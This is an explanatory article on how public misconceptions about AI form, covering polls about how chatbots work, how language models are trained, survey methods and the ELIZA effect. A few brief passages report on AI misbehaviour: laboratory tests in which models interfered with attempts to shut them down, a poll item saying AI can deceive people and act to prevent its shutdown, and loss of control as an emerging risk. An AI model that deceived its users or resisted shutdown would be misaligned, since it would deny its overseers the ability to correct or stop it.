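# How public misconceptions about AI form, persist and resist correction

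## What counts as a misconception about AI?

Misconceptions about artificial intelligence (AI) are mistaken beliefs about how AI systems work, what they can do and how dangerous they are. Research on them is recent and borrows from older work on false beliefs about science, politics and the brain. Much of this new research concerns chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which many people use without ever having heard how it produces answers.

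One misconception about AI is that a chatbot finds its answers in a database. In August 2025 two American organisations, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, polled 2,301 US adults and offered them four accounts of what a chatbot does when asked a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an essay that reanalyses their data, reports that 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", more than any other account. A chatbot is in fact built on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It contains no table of answers. It produces a reply a word or so at a time, and the reply can be fluent and specific but false.

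A misconception about AI is a belief that conflicts with well-established evidence and that people use to explain or predict things, which makes it more than a slip. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot looks up answers in a database will expect it to find a stored answer or none, so they have little reason to suspect that a court case in its reply never happened. The essay's similar conclusion about misplaced trust is an inference, because the poll figures it reports do not show that people who believe this trust chatbots more.

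A person who has no idea how a chatbot works is uninformed rather than mistaken, and can be taught the facts. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) distinguished being uninformed from being misinformed in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, a study of Americans' beliefs about welfare. Misinformed people confidently hold wrong beliefs, which get in the way of teaching them the right facts.

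Polls have difficulty distinguishing misconceptions from guesses. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, asked people the same factual questions twice, on topics such as climate change and vaccines. People who had claimed to be 100% certain of a right answer gave it a probability of about 0.95 the second time, while those who had been equally certain of a wrong answer gave it about 0.75. Graham concludes that most of these wrong answers were guesses that people reasoned out on the spot. None of his questions concerned AI, but the database answer may well be a similar guess, based on the fact that computers look things up. Some unknown share of the 45% who gave it had probably never thought about the question before the pollsters asked.

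Other beliefs were true once. In 2023 OpenAI gave GPT-4 a Python interpreter, which let the chatbot run code as well as write it. At first only paying subscribers who opted in had it, but it later became a default feature. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves et al., 2025) points out that a person who expects a chatbot to run code may therefore be right or wrong depending on the product, the date and the subscription. Someone with an outdated belief needs current information more than a new explanation of how chatbots work. Teachers also have to be careful, because some corrections are now out of date.

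Positions in an open dispute are harder to exclude, and a loose definition of misconception lets them in. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler defined misperceptions as factual beliefs "not supported by clear evidence and expert opinion". Nyhan explains in *Facts and myths about misinformation* that this wording covers unsubstantiated beliefs as well as false ones. By that definition, when experts are split and the evidence is thin, everyone who takes a side has a misperception. A definition should separate beliefs that lack proof from beliefs that the evidence contradicts.

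A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a technology works that guides how people use and judge it. Folk theories are not always misconceptions, since they may be wrong, partly right or good enough to be useful, and experts have them too. They affect how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises research in which people with a computing background or long experience treated a bizarre reply as an error and carried on, while novices thought the chatbot had produced it of its own accord and found it uncanny.

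A neuromyth is a widespread false belief about the brain and learning. According to *Pre-service Science Teachers' Neuroscience Literacy*, the neurosurgeon Alan Crockard coined the word in the 1980s for unscientific ideas about the brain in medical culture. The best-known example is that pupils learn better when teaching matches their visual, auditory or kinaesthetic "learning style". Dekker, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Neuromyths in Education*, trace this belief to a sound finding that different parts of the brain process sights, sounds and movements. Pupils also have preferences. But it doesn't follow that matched teaching improves learning, because those parts of the brain are densely interconnected and children taught in their preferred style do not learn more. Many misconceptions about AI similarly start from something true and draw a conclusion that it doesn't support.

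### How it works, what it can do, how dangerous it is

What could show a belief about AI to be wrong depends on what the belief is about. For beliefs about how a system works, the evidence is the design of the system. O'Brien's team studied conversations from WildChat, a collection of over a million exchanges between anonymous users and a free chatbot from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot's source code is public, and it gave the model no way to browse the web, open files or carry anything over from an earlier session. A user who pasted in a web address and asked for a summary was relying on an ability that did not exist. (Or was trying their luck, which is why O'Brien and colleagues speak of potential misconceptions.)

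We can test beliefs about what AI can do, but each result applies to a particular system at a particular time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, notes that leading systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do when ChatGPT launched. It also calls AI abilities "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at a hard task and fail an easier one. So a single failure or impressive demonstration is weak evidence about whether AI can do something.

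Beliefs about the dangers of AI involve both factual questions and open disputes. It is a fact that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. What experts think is also a factual matter, and anyone who believes that no serious researcher worries about losing control of AI is wrong, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as an emerging risk. The probability of a catastrophe can't be checked in the same way. For risks that depend on future abilities, the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory, and experts who know all of it still disagree, so neither a high estimate nor a low one is a misconception.

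The same goes for whether an AI could have a mind, though people can still get facts wrong within that debate. One option in the Searchlight and Tavern poll was that a human in the background writes each answer. A person who believes this is mistaken whether or not machines can have minds.

### How a chatbot product works

Building a chatbot starts with a great deal of text. The developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to a neural network, a program made of many simple, connected units. Given a stretch of text, the network returns a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that followed and adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights, to reduce the error.

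The standard measure of error is cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.11 if *p* was 0.9 and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01, so confident misses add much more to the error. This stage, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a set of weights that compress the patterns of the training text, with losses. Famous passages may survive word for word, but most of the text does not.

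A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, which is not quite the same as answering a question, so the developer trains it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs and the training rewards the ones they prefer. For mathematics and programming, developers also have a computer check the answers and reward the correct ones. All of this training adjusts the weights that pretraining set.

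Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. The weights then stay the same until the next version. There are exceptions in the laboratory. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) let a model edit its own weights without any training run, and it became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. If products start to work that way, the belief that a model's weights are fixed will also become outdated.

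When someone types a question, the product combines its standing instructions, the conversation so far, and the question into one input. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and a selection rule picks one, often with some randomness. The model then runs again with that token added to the input, and this repeats until the reply is complete. The input has a maximum length, called the context window. Information that is in neither the window nor the weights has no effect on the reply.

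Everything else belongs to the product around the model. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters, web access and connections to other software. When the model outputs a search request, the software runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. Stored memory works similarly. The app adds relevant past text to the input and leaves the model itself unchanged, according to the correct answer to a quiz question in *PatchLens* (2026), a study of how to explain language models to non-experts.

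The belief that a chatbot retrieves its answers from a database is wrong even for products that search the web or consult databases, because the model still composes the reply from the retrieved text and its weights. It can also misreport what the search returned.

### Lin's four distinctions and six misconceptions

The most systematic attempt to sort such errors comes from the psychologist Zhicheng Lin. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, published in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, traces each misconception to a failure to keep two or more things apart, and sets out four distinctions that people lose:

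- what pretraining optimises, as against what the finished product does;
- the whole range of outputs a model has learned to give, as against the one output that a particular prompt and selection rule happened to yield;
- memory in the weights, memory in the current input, and memory that the product stores elsewhere;
- competence at tasks, as against agency, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions of one's own.

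The six misconceptions then fall into place, each with something true in it.

| Belief | What is true in it | What it runs together |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete, or "stochastic parrots" | Pretraining does consist of predicting the next token | Training objective and finished product |
| They are the average of the internet | Pretraining fits the common patterns in its text | Learned range and single output |
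| They just memorise their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | The three kinds of memory |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | Weights stay fixed in use, the input is limited, and products may store more | The three kinds of memory |
| Fine-tuning is a removable safety filter on a neutral core | Products also have separate filters, some of them removable | Weights and external filters |
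| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a body or a human-like mind | Competence and agency |

When people call AI "just autocomplete", "autocomplete" is an accurate description of the mechanism, since even a tool-using system works by predicting one token after another. The mistake is in "just", which implies that this mechanism limits what the product can do. Lin's main evidence is that models do better when developers add tools. On a test of genomics questions, a model with access to a US government biology database scored 0.83, while language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A cleaner comparison tested the same model with and without search results in its input, and GPT-4 was 32.6–49.0% more accurate on questions about current facts when it had them.

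A sceptic can fairly reply that in both cases the knowledge came from the database. Further training seems to be a better argument. Rewarding a model for a correct proof is a different objective from predicting the next word of a web page, so "it only learned to predict internet text" is false of current chatbots even without tools. In 2025, systems with this kind of training solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. This doesn't settle whether the models understand mathematics, but it does mean that nobody can work out what a chatbot will fail at from the word "autocomplete".

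Users make two opposite errors about chatbot memory. Some think a chatbot learns from their chats and keeps everything, and others think each conversation starts from nothing. The second belief arises easily. In November 2025, for example, MIT News told readers that a model won't remember what a user told it today when that person starts a new conversation. That is true of a bare model, whose weights do not change, but not of a chatbot with a memory feature switched on.

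ChatGPT shows why it is more useful to ask where information is stored than whether the chatbot remembers a user. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources the product may draw on, and says that the product does not retain every detail. Recall is also imperfect. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* relays OpenAI's own measurements, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and switching memory off does not delete old chats. The belief that the model learns from conversations is also partly true, but with a delay. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on,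 so a conversation today can have some influence on the weights of a later model.

Lin's last entry is different from the others. Although he rejects both the claim that language models think like humans and the claim that they understand nothing, he also states that they have no human-like understanding, no unified beliefs or intentions and no phenomenal consciousness (roughly, no felt experience), and he calls questions about their moral standing premature. These statements take a position in a live dispute, yet he concludes that the framework does not settle whether the models genuinely understand. Many people share the position in his statements. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, for example, describes chatbots as imitating an understanding they lack. Others are still running experiments. A November 2026 article in Quanta Magazine's *What's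 up in Large language models* covers researchers who insert artificial "thoughts" into models to find out how far the models can detect their own internal states.

The entry is right on a narrower point. Fluent, friendly prose in the first person is weak evidence of a mind, because developers train chatbots to write that way. Someone who infers feelings from the tone of a reply has reasoned badly, but their conclusion could still be true.

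### How a survey experiment works

To find out whether an explanation changes a belief, researchers often run a survey experiment. They randomly assign respondents to groups. One group reads a text, such as an explanation of how chatbots work, and another reads something unrelated or nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average in age, schooling, politics and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the text.

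Details of the questionnaire matter. The *PatchLens* researchers gave both groups the same quiz and shuffled the order of questions and answers, so that an option's position could not help anyone. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants who received a mechanistic explanation of language models also had to answer comprehension questions about it. Without such a check, researchers cannot tell whether an explanation failed to persuade people or whether people did not understand it.

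Researchers usually report the result in percentage points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people read nothing and 45% choose the database answer, while 1,000 others read a short explanation and 35% choose it. The effect is 10 percentage points, or about 100 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 readers. The same change is a relative fall of 22%, which sounds larger. The 10 points are a net figure, since the explanation might have moved 130 people away from the database answer and 30 towards it.

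The estimate is subject to chance. With groups of 1,000, the 95% interval in this example runs from roughly 6 to 14 points. With groups of 100, it would run from about −4 to 24, so the researchers could not rule out that the text did nothing. Even a narrow interval doesn't show what kind of change took place. If Graham is right about guessing, some of those 100 people never held the belief and just guessed better after reading a hint. Only a second survey weeks later can show how much of the difference lasts.

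## What do people get wrong about AI?

Most Americans know what chatbots are for, but far fewer know how chatbots work. The table shows the results of four questions from the August 2025 Searchlight and Tavern poll, as reported in *How do people think AI works?*

| Question | Right answer | Most popular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots mainly do? | Write and answer questions with text (86%) | Play video games, or control robots (5% each) |
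| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (39%) | Programmers wrote rules for it (33%) |
| What does a chatbot do when someone asks it a question? | It guesses the next words from patterns it learned (28%) | It looks up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
| What is an AI "hallucination"? | The AI makes something up (51%) | The AI creates images in its mind (21%) |

On the third question, another 21% thought that chatbots follow a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought there was a human in the background. On the second question, 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. In nearly all of these wrong answers, a person has prepared the reply, or at least the rules for producing it, in advance.

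People who regularly use chatbots did no better on the third question. Only 27% chose the right answer, and 44% chose the database. Frequent users did better on how AI learns, as did college graduates and members of Generation Z, the youngest adults in the poll. Non-users were slightly more likely than users to know what a hallucination is (52% against 49%), which the essay calls surprising. But only about 30% of the sample, or some 700 people, used chatbots even sometimes, and with groups of that size, a gap of less than five points could plausibly be due to chance.

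The essay also concludes from the hallucination question that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, which goes too far because the question tests whether people know a piece of jargon. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant may never have heard the word. In a national poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 49% of Americans said they can trust AI-generated information only some of the time and 27% said hardly ever, which suggests that suspicion of AI is widespread. Only 21% trusted it most or almost all of the time, roughly the same as in April 2025.

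The Quinnipiac figures also cast some doubt on the idea that the database belief makes people trust chatbots too much. Even if everyone in the trusting 21% believed in the database, more than half of the 45% who believe in it would trust AI only some of the time or less. This estimate is rough because the two polls used different samples and questions. Still, many people seem to think both that a chatbot looks up exact answers and that it is often wrong.

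### Are these beliefs or guesses?

In a larger survey, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) questioned 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Before the survey's main experiment, which was on political messages, they asked how AIs like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work. Respondents chose among three descriptions of very large models: the models "can predict patterns in texts, pictures and videos"; they have developed a form of intelligence by replicating how the human brain works; or they use an elaborate set of predefined rules to understand context and give plausible answers. The first is correct, and 24% chose it. A correct answer could earn 50 cents, in dollars or euros, if the computer drew that question for payment.

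Anyone choosing at random among three answers would be right a third of the time, so the respondents did worse than chance. The usual way to allow for guessing assumes that a share *k* of people know the answer and that everyone else picks blindly among *m* options. The share who answer correctly, *p*, is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*, which rearranges to

*k* = (*p* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*).

On the Searchlight question about what a chatbot does with a prompt, 28% of people chose the right answer from four options. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed blindly, about 4% of Americans knew it. On the paid question, 24% chose the right answer from three options, and the same calculation gives −14%, which is impossible. People therefore can't all have been guessing blindly, and at least one wrong answer attracted them more than the right one did. The Searchlight results have the same pattern.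 Blind guessing would have sent about a quarter of people to each answer, but 45% chose the database and 6% chose the human in the background.

This rules out blind guessing, but it doesn't show that people had a settled belief. Reasoned guesses like those Graham found would produce the same pattern, since anyone can work out that no human could type that fast. Paying people 50 cents doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives them a reason to think harder but not the knowledge they lack.

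The wording probably matters too. The predefined-rules option contains a true phrase, since chatbots do give plausible answers, and the brain option builds on the fact that neural networks are loosely inspired by the brain. Respondents had also just read a definition of AI as algorithms that "act intelligently". In the Searchlight poll, the correct option described the chatbot as "guessing", which may have sounded too unflattering for a product that writes decent essays, while the database option referred to the "exact" answer. By 2025 some chatbots did search the web, so users who had seen links under a reply had some reason to choose the database.

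Neither question seems to have let people say that they didn't know. The Searchlight shares add up to 100% without such an answer, and the paid question had only three options. When Battiston and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words how AI and automation are changing jobs, 29% gave answers that amounted to "don't know". A similar share might have said so about chatbots, given the chance. The problem is worse for people who have never used a chatbot, who made up 42% of the Searchlight sample.

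A better survey would include a "don't know" option, ask people how sure they are and ask them the same question again some weeks later. Battiston and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their forecasts about jobs but not in their answer about chatbots. Until someone runs such a survey about AI, the fairest reading of the 45% is that the database is the explanation Americans most easily think of when they need one.

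### Robots, brains and contradictory ideas

For the Pew Research Center report *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and asked them, in an open-ended question, which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. The next most common answers were robots and science fiction (8%), including films such as *The Terminator*, then images and videos (7%) and generative AI or language models (6%). Another 3% named search engines.

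These answers are associations, and thinking of the Terminator first doesn't mean believing it exists. But they do suggest that most Americans don't picture AI mainly as a robot. Pew had not asked the question before, so the survey can't show whether this has changed. The share of people who had heard or read a lot about AI did rise, from 26% in 2022 to 48%, but only 18% of adults were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots.

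In *Myths, mis- and preconceptions of artificial intelligence*, Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues (2023) reviewed empirical studies of what students and teachers think about AI. They narrowed 591 records to 25 studies, extracted 110 separate ideas, and sorted these into 42 categories and eight themes.

The most common ideas were fairly general. In five studies, learners knew little about AI or misunderstood it, and in four they could not distinguish machine learning, neural networks and deep learning. Five studies found that people treated AI as humanlike. In another five, learners thought of AI mainly as particular applications, such as robots, digital assistants or recommendation systems. Six recorded worries about what AI would do to people and society.

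Many misconceptions about AI contradict each other. Some learners thought that AI works like the human brain, and others that the two are nothing alike. Some thought that AI does tasks without any human input, and others that it can't learn or function without people. One study of schoolteachers found both the belief that AI can be completely objective and the belief that it is always biased. A lesson that corrects one of these beliefs could therefore push some of the class towards its opposite. *(Mis)conceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (Bahr, 2026) cites research in science education showing that people's ideas are flexible, so the same person may hold contradictory beliefs in different contexts.

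Not all of the review's 42 categories are errors. For example, "AI algorithms make mistakes" is true. Bewersdorff and colleagues say that some of the ideas are correct and some are quite sophisticated. The review's counts show how many studies reported each belief, and many of those studies were small, with a median sample of 81 people and a minimum of six. A belief that appears in five of 25 studies could therefore be common or rare in the population.

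The researchers ran their search on 13 and 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they could learn little from the studies about how people understand chatbots. A later review, *(Mis)conceptions and perceptions of artificial intelligence*, covers 45 articles on people without a background in AI. It groups their beliefs into 19 themes under four headings: what AI is, how it works, fears, and hopes. It also finds that patterns of misconception differ by age group.

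Bahr, who studies computer science education at Heidelberg University, lists some misunderstandings that he and his colleagues have documented more recently. People assume that more data always makes a system better, although irrelevant data can make it worse. They think programmers know exactly how an AI reaches its conclusions, when even experts often can't explain a particular output of a neural network. They also assume that AI decisions are objective. To measure such ideas, researchers use a concept inventory, a mostly multiple-choice questionnaire. Its answer options come from interviews, so the wrong ones reflect what people really say, which is better than having a pollster make them up.

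But somebody still has to decide which answers are right, and Bahr's own list shows how hard that is. He calls today's leading chatbots "just stochastic parrots with good marketing", whereas Lin treats "just stochastic parrots" as a misconception. Bahr also counts it as an error to think that a general AI already exists, arguing that every current system specialises in a particular task, such as generating text. Whether he is right depends on what "general" means, and a system that writes code, translates and passes law exams by generating text is hard to call specialised. A student could lose marks on either point for holding a position that some researchers defend.

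Other lists of AI myths are not based on data. TU Graz's *Seven Myths of AI use* (2026), for instance, describes seven statements about AI as misconceptions and openly acknowledges that its arguments go beyond the current evidence. Such lists can be useful to teachers, but they show what experts find annoying more than what the public believes.

### Overestimates and underestimates

People misjudge what AI can do in both directions. The learners who thought that AI can be completely objective were overestimating it. Others thought that AI can't be creative, or can't match human creativity, which is harder to maintain now that AI systems produce publishable images and new mathematical proofs. (Whether that deserves the name creativity is partly a question about the word.)

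Beliefs about AI's effect on jobs are a special case because they are forecasts. Two-thirds of respondents in Battiston and colleagues' comparison group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next five years. The researchers call the public "overly pessimistic", but nobody knows yet whether the forecast is wrong, so it can't be counted as a misconception. In five of the studies that Bewersdorff and colleagues reviewed, physicians, radiologists, teachers or students of these subjects did not believe that AI would replace people in their own profession, although many learners expected it to cause job losses in general. This pattern does look like a mistake, because if every profession expects losses only in others, at least one must be wrong, though the surveys can't show which.

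Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) tests beliefs about abilities more directly. The polling firm surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the results. For each of 16 abilities, respondents said whether AI already had it, would have it within some number of years or would never have it, or that they were not sure.

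About a quarter of respondents (24%) got at least 12 of the 16 items right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. They knew more about AI's useful abilities than its alarming ones. Many knew that AI can recommend films and translate text, but just under half knew that it can deceive humans, and fewer still knew that it can act to prevent people from shutting it down. High scorers used AI about as often as everyone else, which fits the Searchlight finding that using chatbots teaches people little about them.

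However, the pollsters marked people right for saying that AI can't experience genuine emotions. Most people would agree, but whether an AI could have feelings is still disputed, so a knowledge test shouldn't mark either answer right.

High scorers also saw more danger. Asked about "superhuman AI", meaning systems far better than the best humans at almost every mental task, 79% of high scorers called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop it, compared with 48% of low scorers. But high scorers were also more impressed by most of the benefits. For AI at the level of human experts, 91% called curing diseases a good reason to go ahead, compared with 68% of low scorers. The results therefore don't show that knowledge simply makes people more worried about AI. High scorers were more likely to call almost every reason a good one, whether for or against. Some low scorers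 may have been unsure or clicking through the survey, which would also lower their test scores.

### What would make AI dangerous?

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many AI researchers and company leaders signed it. In a survey of Americans that year, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

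In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Moss and Sleegers (2023) asked a new sample of 1,101 US adults, recruited online, whether they agreed with the statement and why. Among the 342 who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more (36%), and many named climate change. Another 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet.

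None of these reasons is a misconception in itself. The first is a judgement about priorities, and the second is a position in an open dispute. The third may well have been true of 2023's systems, but that doesn't mean nobody needed to prepare.

The classic errors about AI risk were much rarer. About 9% of those who disagreed said that AI would inevitably stay under human control, some because it can only do what people program it to do. Another 5% thought that AI could not cause harm, typically because it would have no feelings or consciousness. Two people said that AI has no body, and 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. At most about 50 people, fewer than 5% of everyone in the survey, gave a reason about control, capability or bodies.

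Moss and Sleegers counted only what respondents wrote down, so their figures don't show how many people hold these beliefs. Someone who wrote that AI won't kill anyone, for example, may have been thinking that it could be switched off. People can also come up with reasons after they have made up their minds. But the figures are evidence against the idea that most people who rejected the statement did so because they didn't understand AI.

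People are wrong to think that AI would need to be conscious to be dangerous, because harm depends on what a system does. Computer viruses aren't conscious, but they have shut down hospitals. It is also wrong to think that AI can only do what people program it to do, because developers train language models rather than write rules for them. A third of the Searchlight respondents thought that programmers had written the rules. That belief might lead them to think that AI can't surprise its makers, but this is a guess because the two surveys questioned different people.

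The belief that "we could always switch it off" is harder to assess. OpenAI can switch off ChatGPT, but no company can switch off a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded, so "always" is wrong even today. Whether a future system could stop people from switching it off is disputed. Some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in laboratory tests, but these tests usually set up a conflict between being switched off and finishing a task, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. Bryson Gillette's 2025 figure on shutdown is the nearest thing to newer data on this belief, but it is also weak evidence, because a person who got the question wrong may have believed that AI can always be switched off or may just not have heard of the tests.

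The same poll also has more recent figures on extinction. In it, 66% of respondents called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called it a bad one. The 23% may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, or misread the double negative in "bad reason not to develop". The pollsters had told respondents beforehand that critics warn of "extreme risks", which may have led others to call it a good reason.

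### Who is missing?

Nearly all the polling evidence is American, though Battiston and colleagues add Germany and Italy, which are also rich Western countries. The review by Bewersdorff and colleagues includes studies from six African countries, Argentina, Japan, South Korea and several countries in the Middle East, but far more from Europe and North America. Its list of countries does not include India or China. The review also covered only work in English, so it would have excluded a study of Chinese schoolchildren published in Chinese.

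Researchers have missed some groups within the countries they have covered. The national polls questioned adults, and what is known about children comes from small studies in schools. Almost all the learners in the older review were pupils, university students (mostly in medicine) or teachers. Bewersdorff and colleagues found no studies of lawyers, journalists, managers or artists, whose work AI also affects.

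Online surveys may also lose the people who know least. About a third of those who started the survey by Battiston and colleagues did not finish it. Those who quit at the screen with questions about a text they had just read were more often young, on low incomes and without much schooling.

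## Where do these beliefs come from?

Few people have been taught how chatbots work, so most of their beliefs must come from elsewhere. They can compare a chatbot with technology they already know, judge it by the way it talks, or repeat what journalists, film-makers, advertisers and experts have told them. Only randomised experiments can show that one of these causes a belief, and researchers have run them on chatbot design and on messages about AI. The rest of the evidence comes from interviews, archives and surveys, which can show only that an influence and a belief occur together.

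### Search engines and ordinary programs

Many users think of a chatbot as a kind of search engine. Some of the ChatGPT users interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) pictured what the researchers call a "super searcher", which looks for the keywords of a question on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. For *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), researchers gave people a chatbot alongside an ordinary search engine. One participant assumed the chatbot was summarising the same pages the search engine had found, another compared it to the short answers Google gives to some questions, and a third had no idea where its replies came from. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports similar assumptions among women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health.

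It makes sense to compare AI chatbots to search engines, which have also answered typed questions within seconds for decades. Ordinary programs offer another comparison, because programmers do write the rules that a spreadsheet or a cash machine follows. That may be why a third of the Searchlight respondents thought programmers had written rules for AI too.

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and explain their choice. It collected 11,790 valid answers between May 2023 and August 2024. About 9% of people compared AI to a search engine and 5% to a library or encyclopedia. One described a computer loaded with data in which every item is tied to a keyword, which is essentially a database. Together, the search engine and library groups are much smaller than the 45% who chose the database when the Searchlight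 poll offered it as an answer. The study asked for a metaphor for AI and the poll asked for a fact about chatbots, but the gap fits the suspicion that many of the 45% were making a reasoned guess.

AI summaries have since made the comparison more accurate. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to the Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026). These summaries do draw on web pages that the search engine has retrieved, so people who assume all chatbots work this way are generalising from a true case. But the belief can't have begun with the summaries, because the 2023 interviews took place before Google added them to its ordinary results.

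No experiment has tested whether search engines cause the database belief. The closest evidence is from interviews, where people make the comparison in their own words. But people who have to explain a strange machine to a researcher will compare it to a familiar one, so the interview itself may produce the comparison. A better test would be easy to run. Researchers could give newcomers the same chatbot, either inside a search page or in its own app, and ask both groups how it works.

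### Conversation

People saw minds in talking programs long before language models existed. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program, written by Weizenbaum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that could hold a typed conversation in English. It searched each sentence for keywords, chose the most important one and applied a template attached to it. Given "It seems that you hate me", for example, the program matched "you" and "me", kept the words between them and added a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The template would have worked just as well with a nonsense word in place of "hate". If the program found no keyword, it brought back something the user had said earlier or made an empty remark such as "Please go on".

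Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their words back to them. He chose this setting because a therapist can hold a conversation without showing any knowledge of the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. The patient credits the therapist with knowledge and insight, and ELIZA's users did the same for the program. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for research on how people and machines communicate, not as a chatbot.

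Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew that it was a program, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. Her behaviour seemed to contradict the opening remark of his paper on ELIZA, that a program loses its magic once someone explains how it works. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, quotes his 1976 conclusion that short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The habit of reading understanding into a computer's words is now called the ELIZA effect.

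The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Weizenbaum was in the room while she typed, and most people would want privacy to write about their feelings, even in a diary. He never named her. The project found that he or someone else had tidied up the sample conversation he published, which was with another unnamed woman, or possibly the same one. By his own account, she knew she was talking to a machine. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* describes research in which people treated computers socially even while saying outright that computers are not human.

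Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model (*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 2025). The researchers told everyone that it was a chatbot and instructed it not to pretend to be human. Afterwards, 68% of people rated it at least somewhat humanlike and 75% rated it conscious.

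The 75% figure may not mean much. When the researchers asked in an open question what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of people mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view, and 23% its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that people may also call a chatbot conscious without believing it. A five-point scale can't distinguish people who believe it from people who mean it as a compliment.

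In a second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues randomly gave 2,400 people in six countries one of four versions of the chatbot. The most humanlike one had a human name and emoji, wrote casually, varied its speed, and was warm and curious about the user. On the five-point scale from machinelike to humanlike, people rated it 0.39 points higher than the plainest version (95% interval 0.25 to 0.52). The effect was clear in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Ratings of consciousness and intelligence did not differ significantly.

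The experiment is good causal evidence that design makes a chatbot seem more human, but not that design makes people believe it has a mind. Ratings of consciousness may already have been too high to rise much further, though. Every version was fluent, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of fluency.

What a chatbot talks about also seems to affect how conscious people think it is. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) asked 123 South Koreans to rate how conscious an AI seemed in each of 99 passages written by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The researchers had scored the passages for eight features, such as fluency, empathy and knowledge, and they worked out which features went with higher ratings for each person. The AI tended to seem more conscious in passages where it reflected on itself or expressed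 emotions, and less conscious in passages heavy with knowledge. The researchers didn't vary one feature at a time, so something else about the emotional passages could have raised the ratings.

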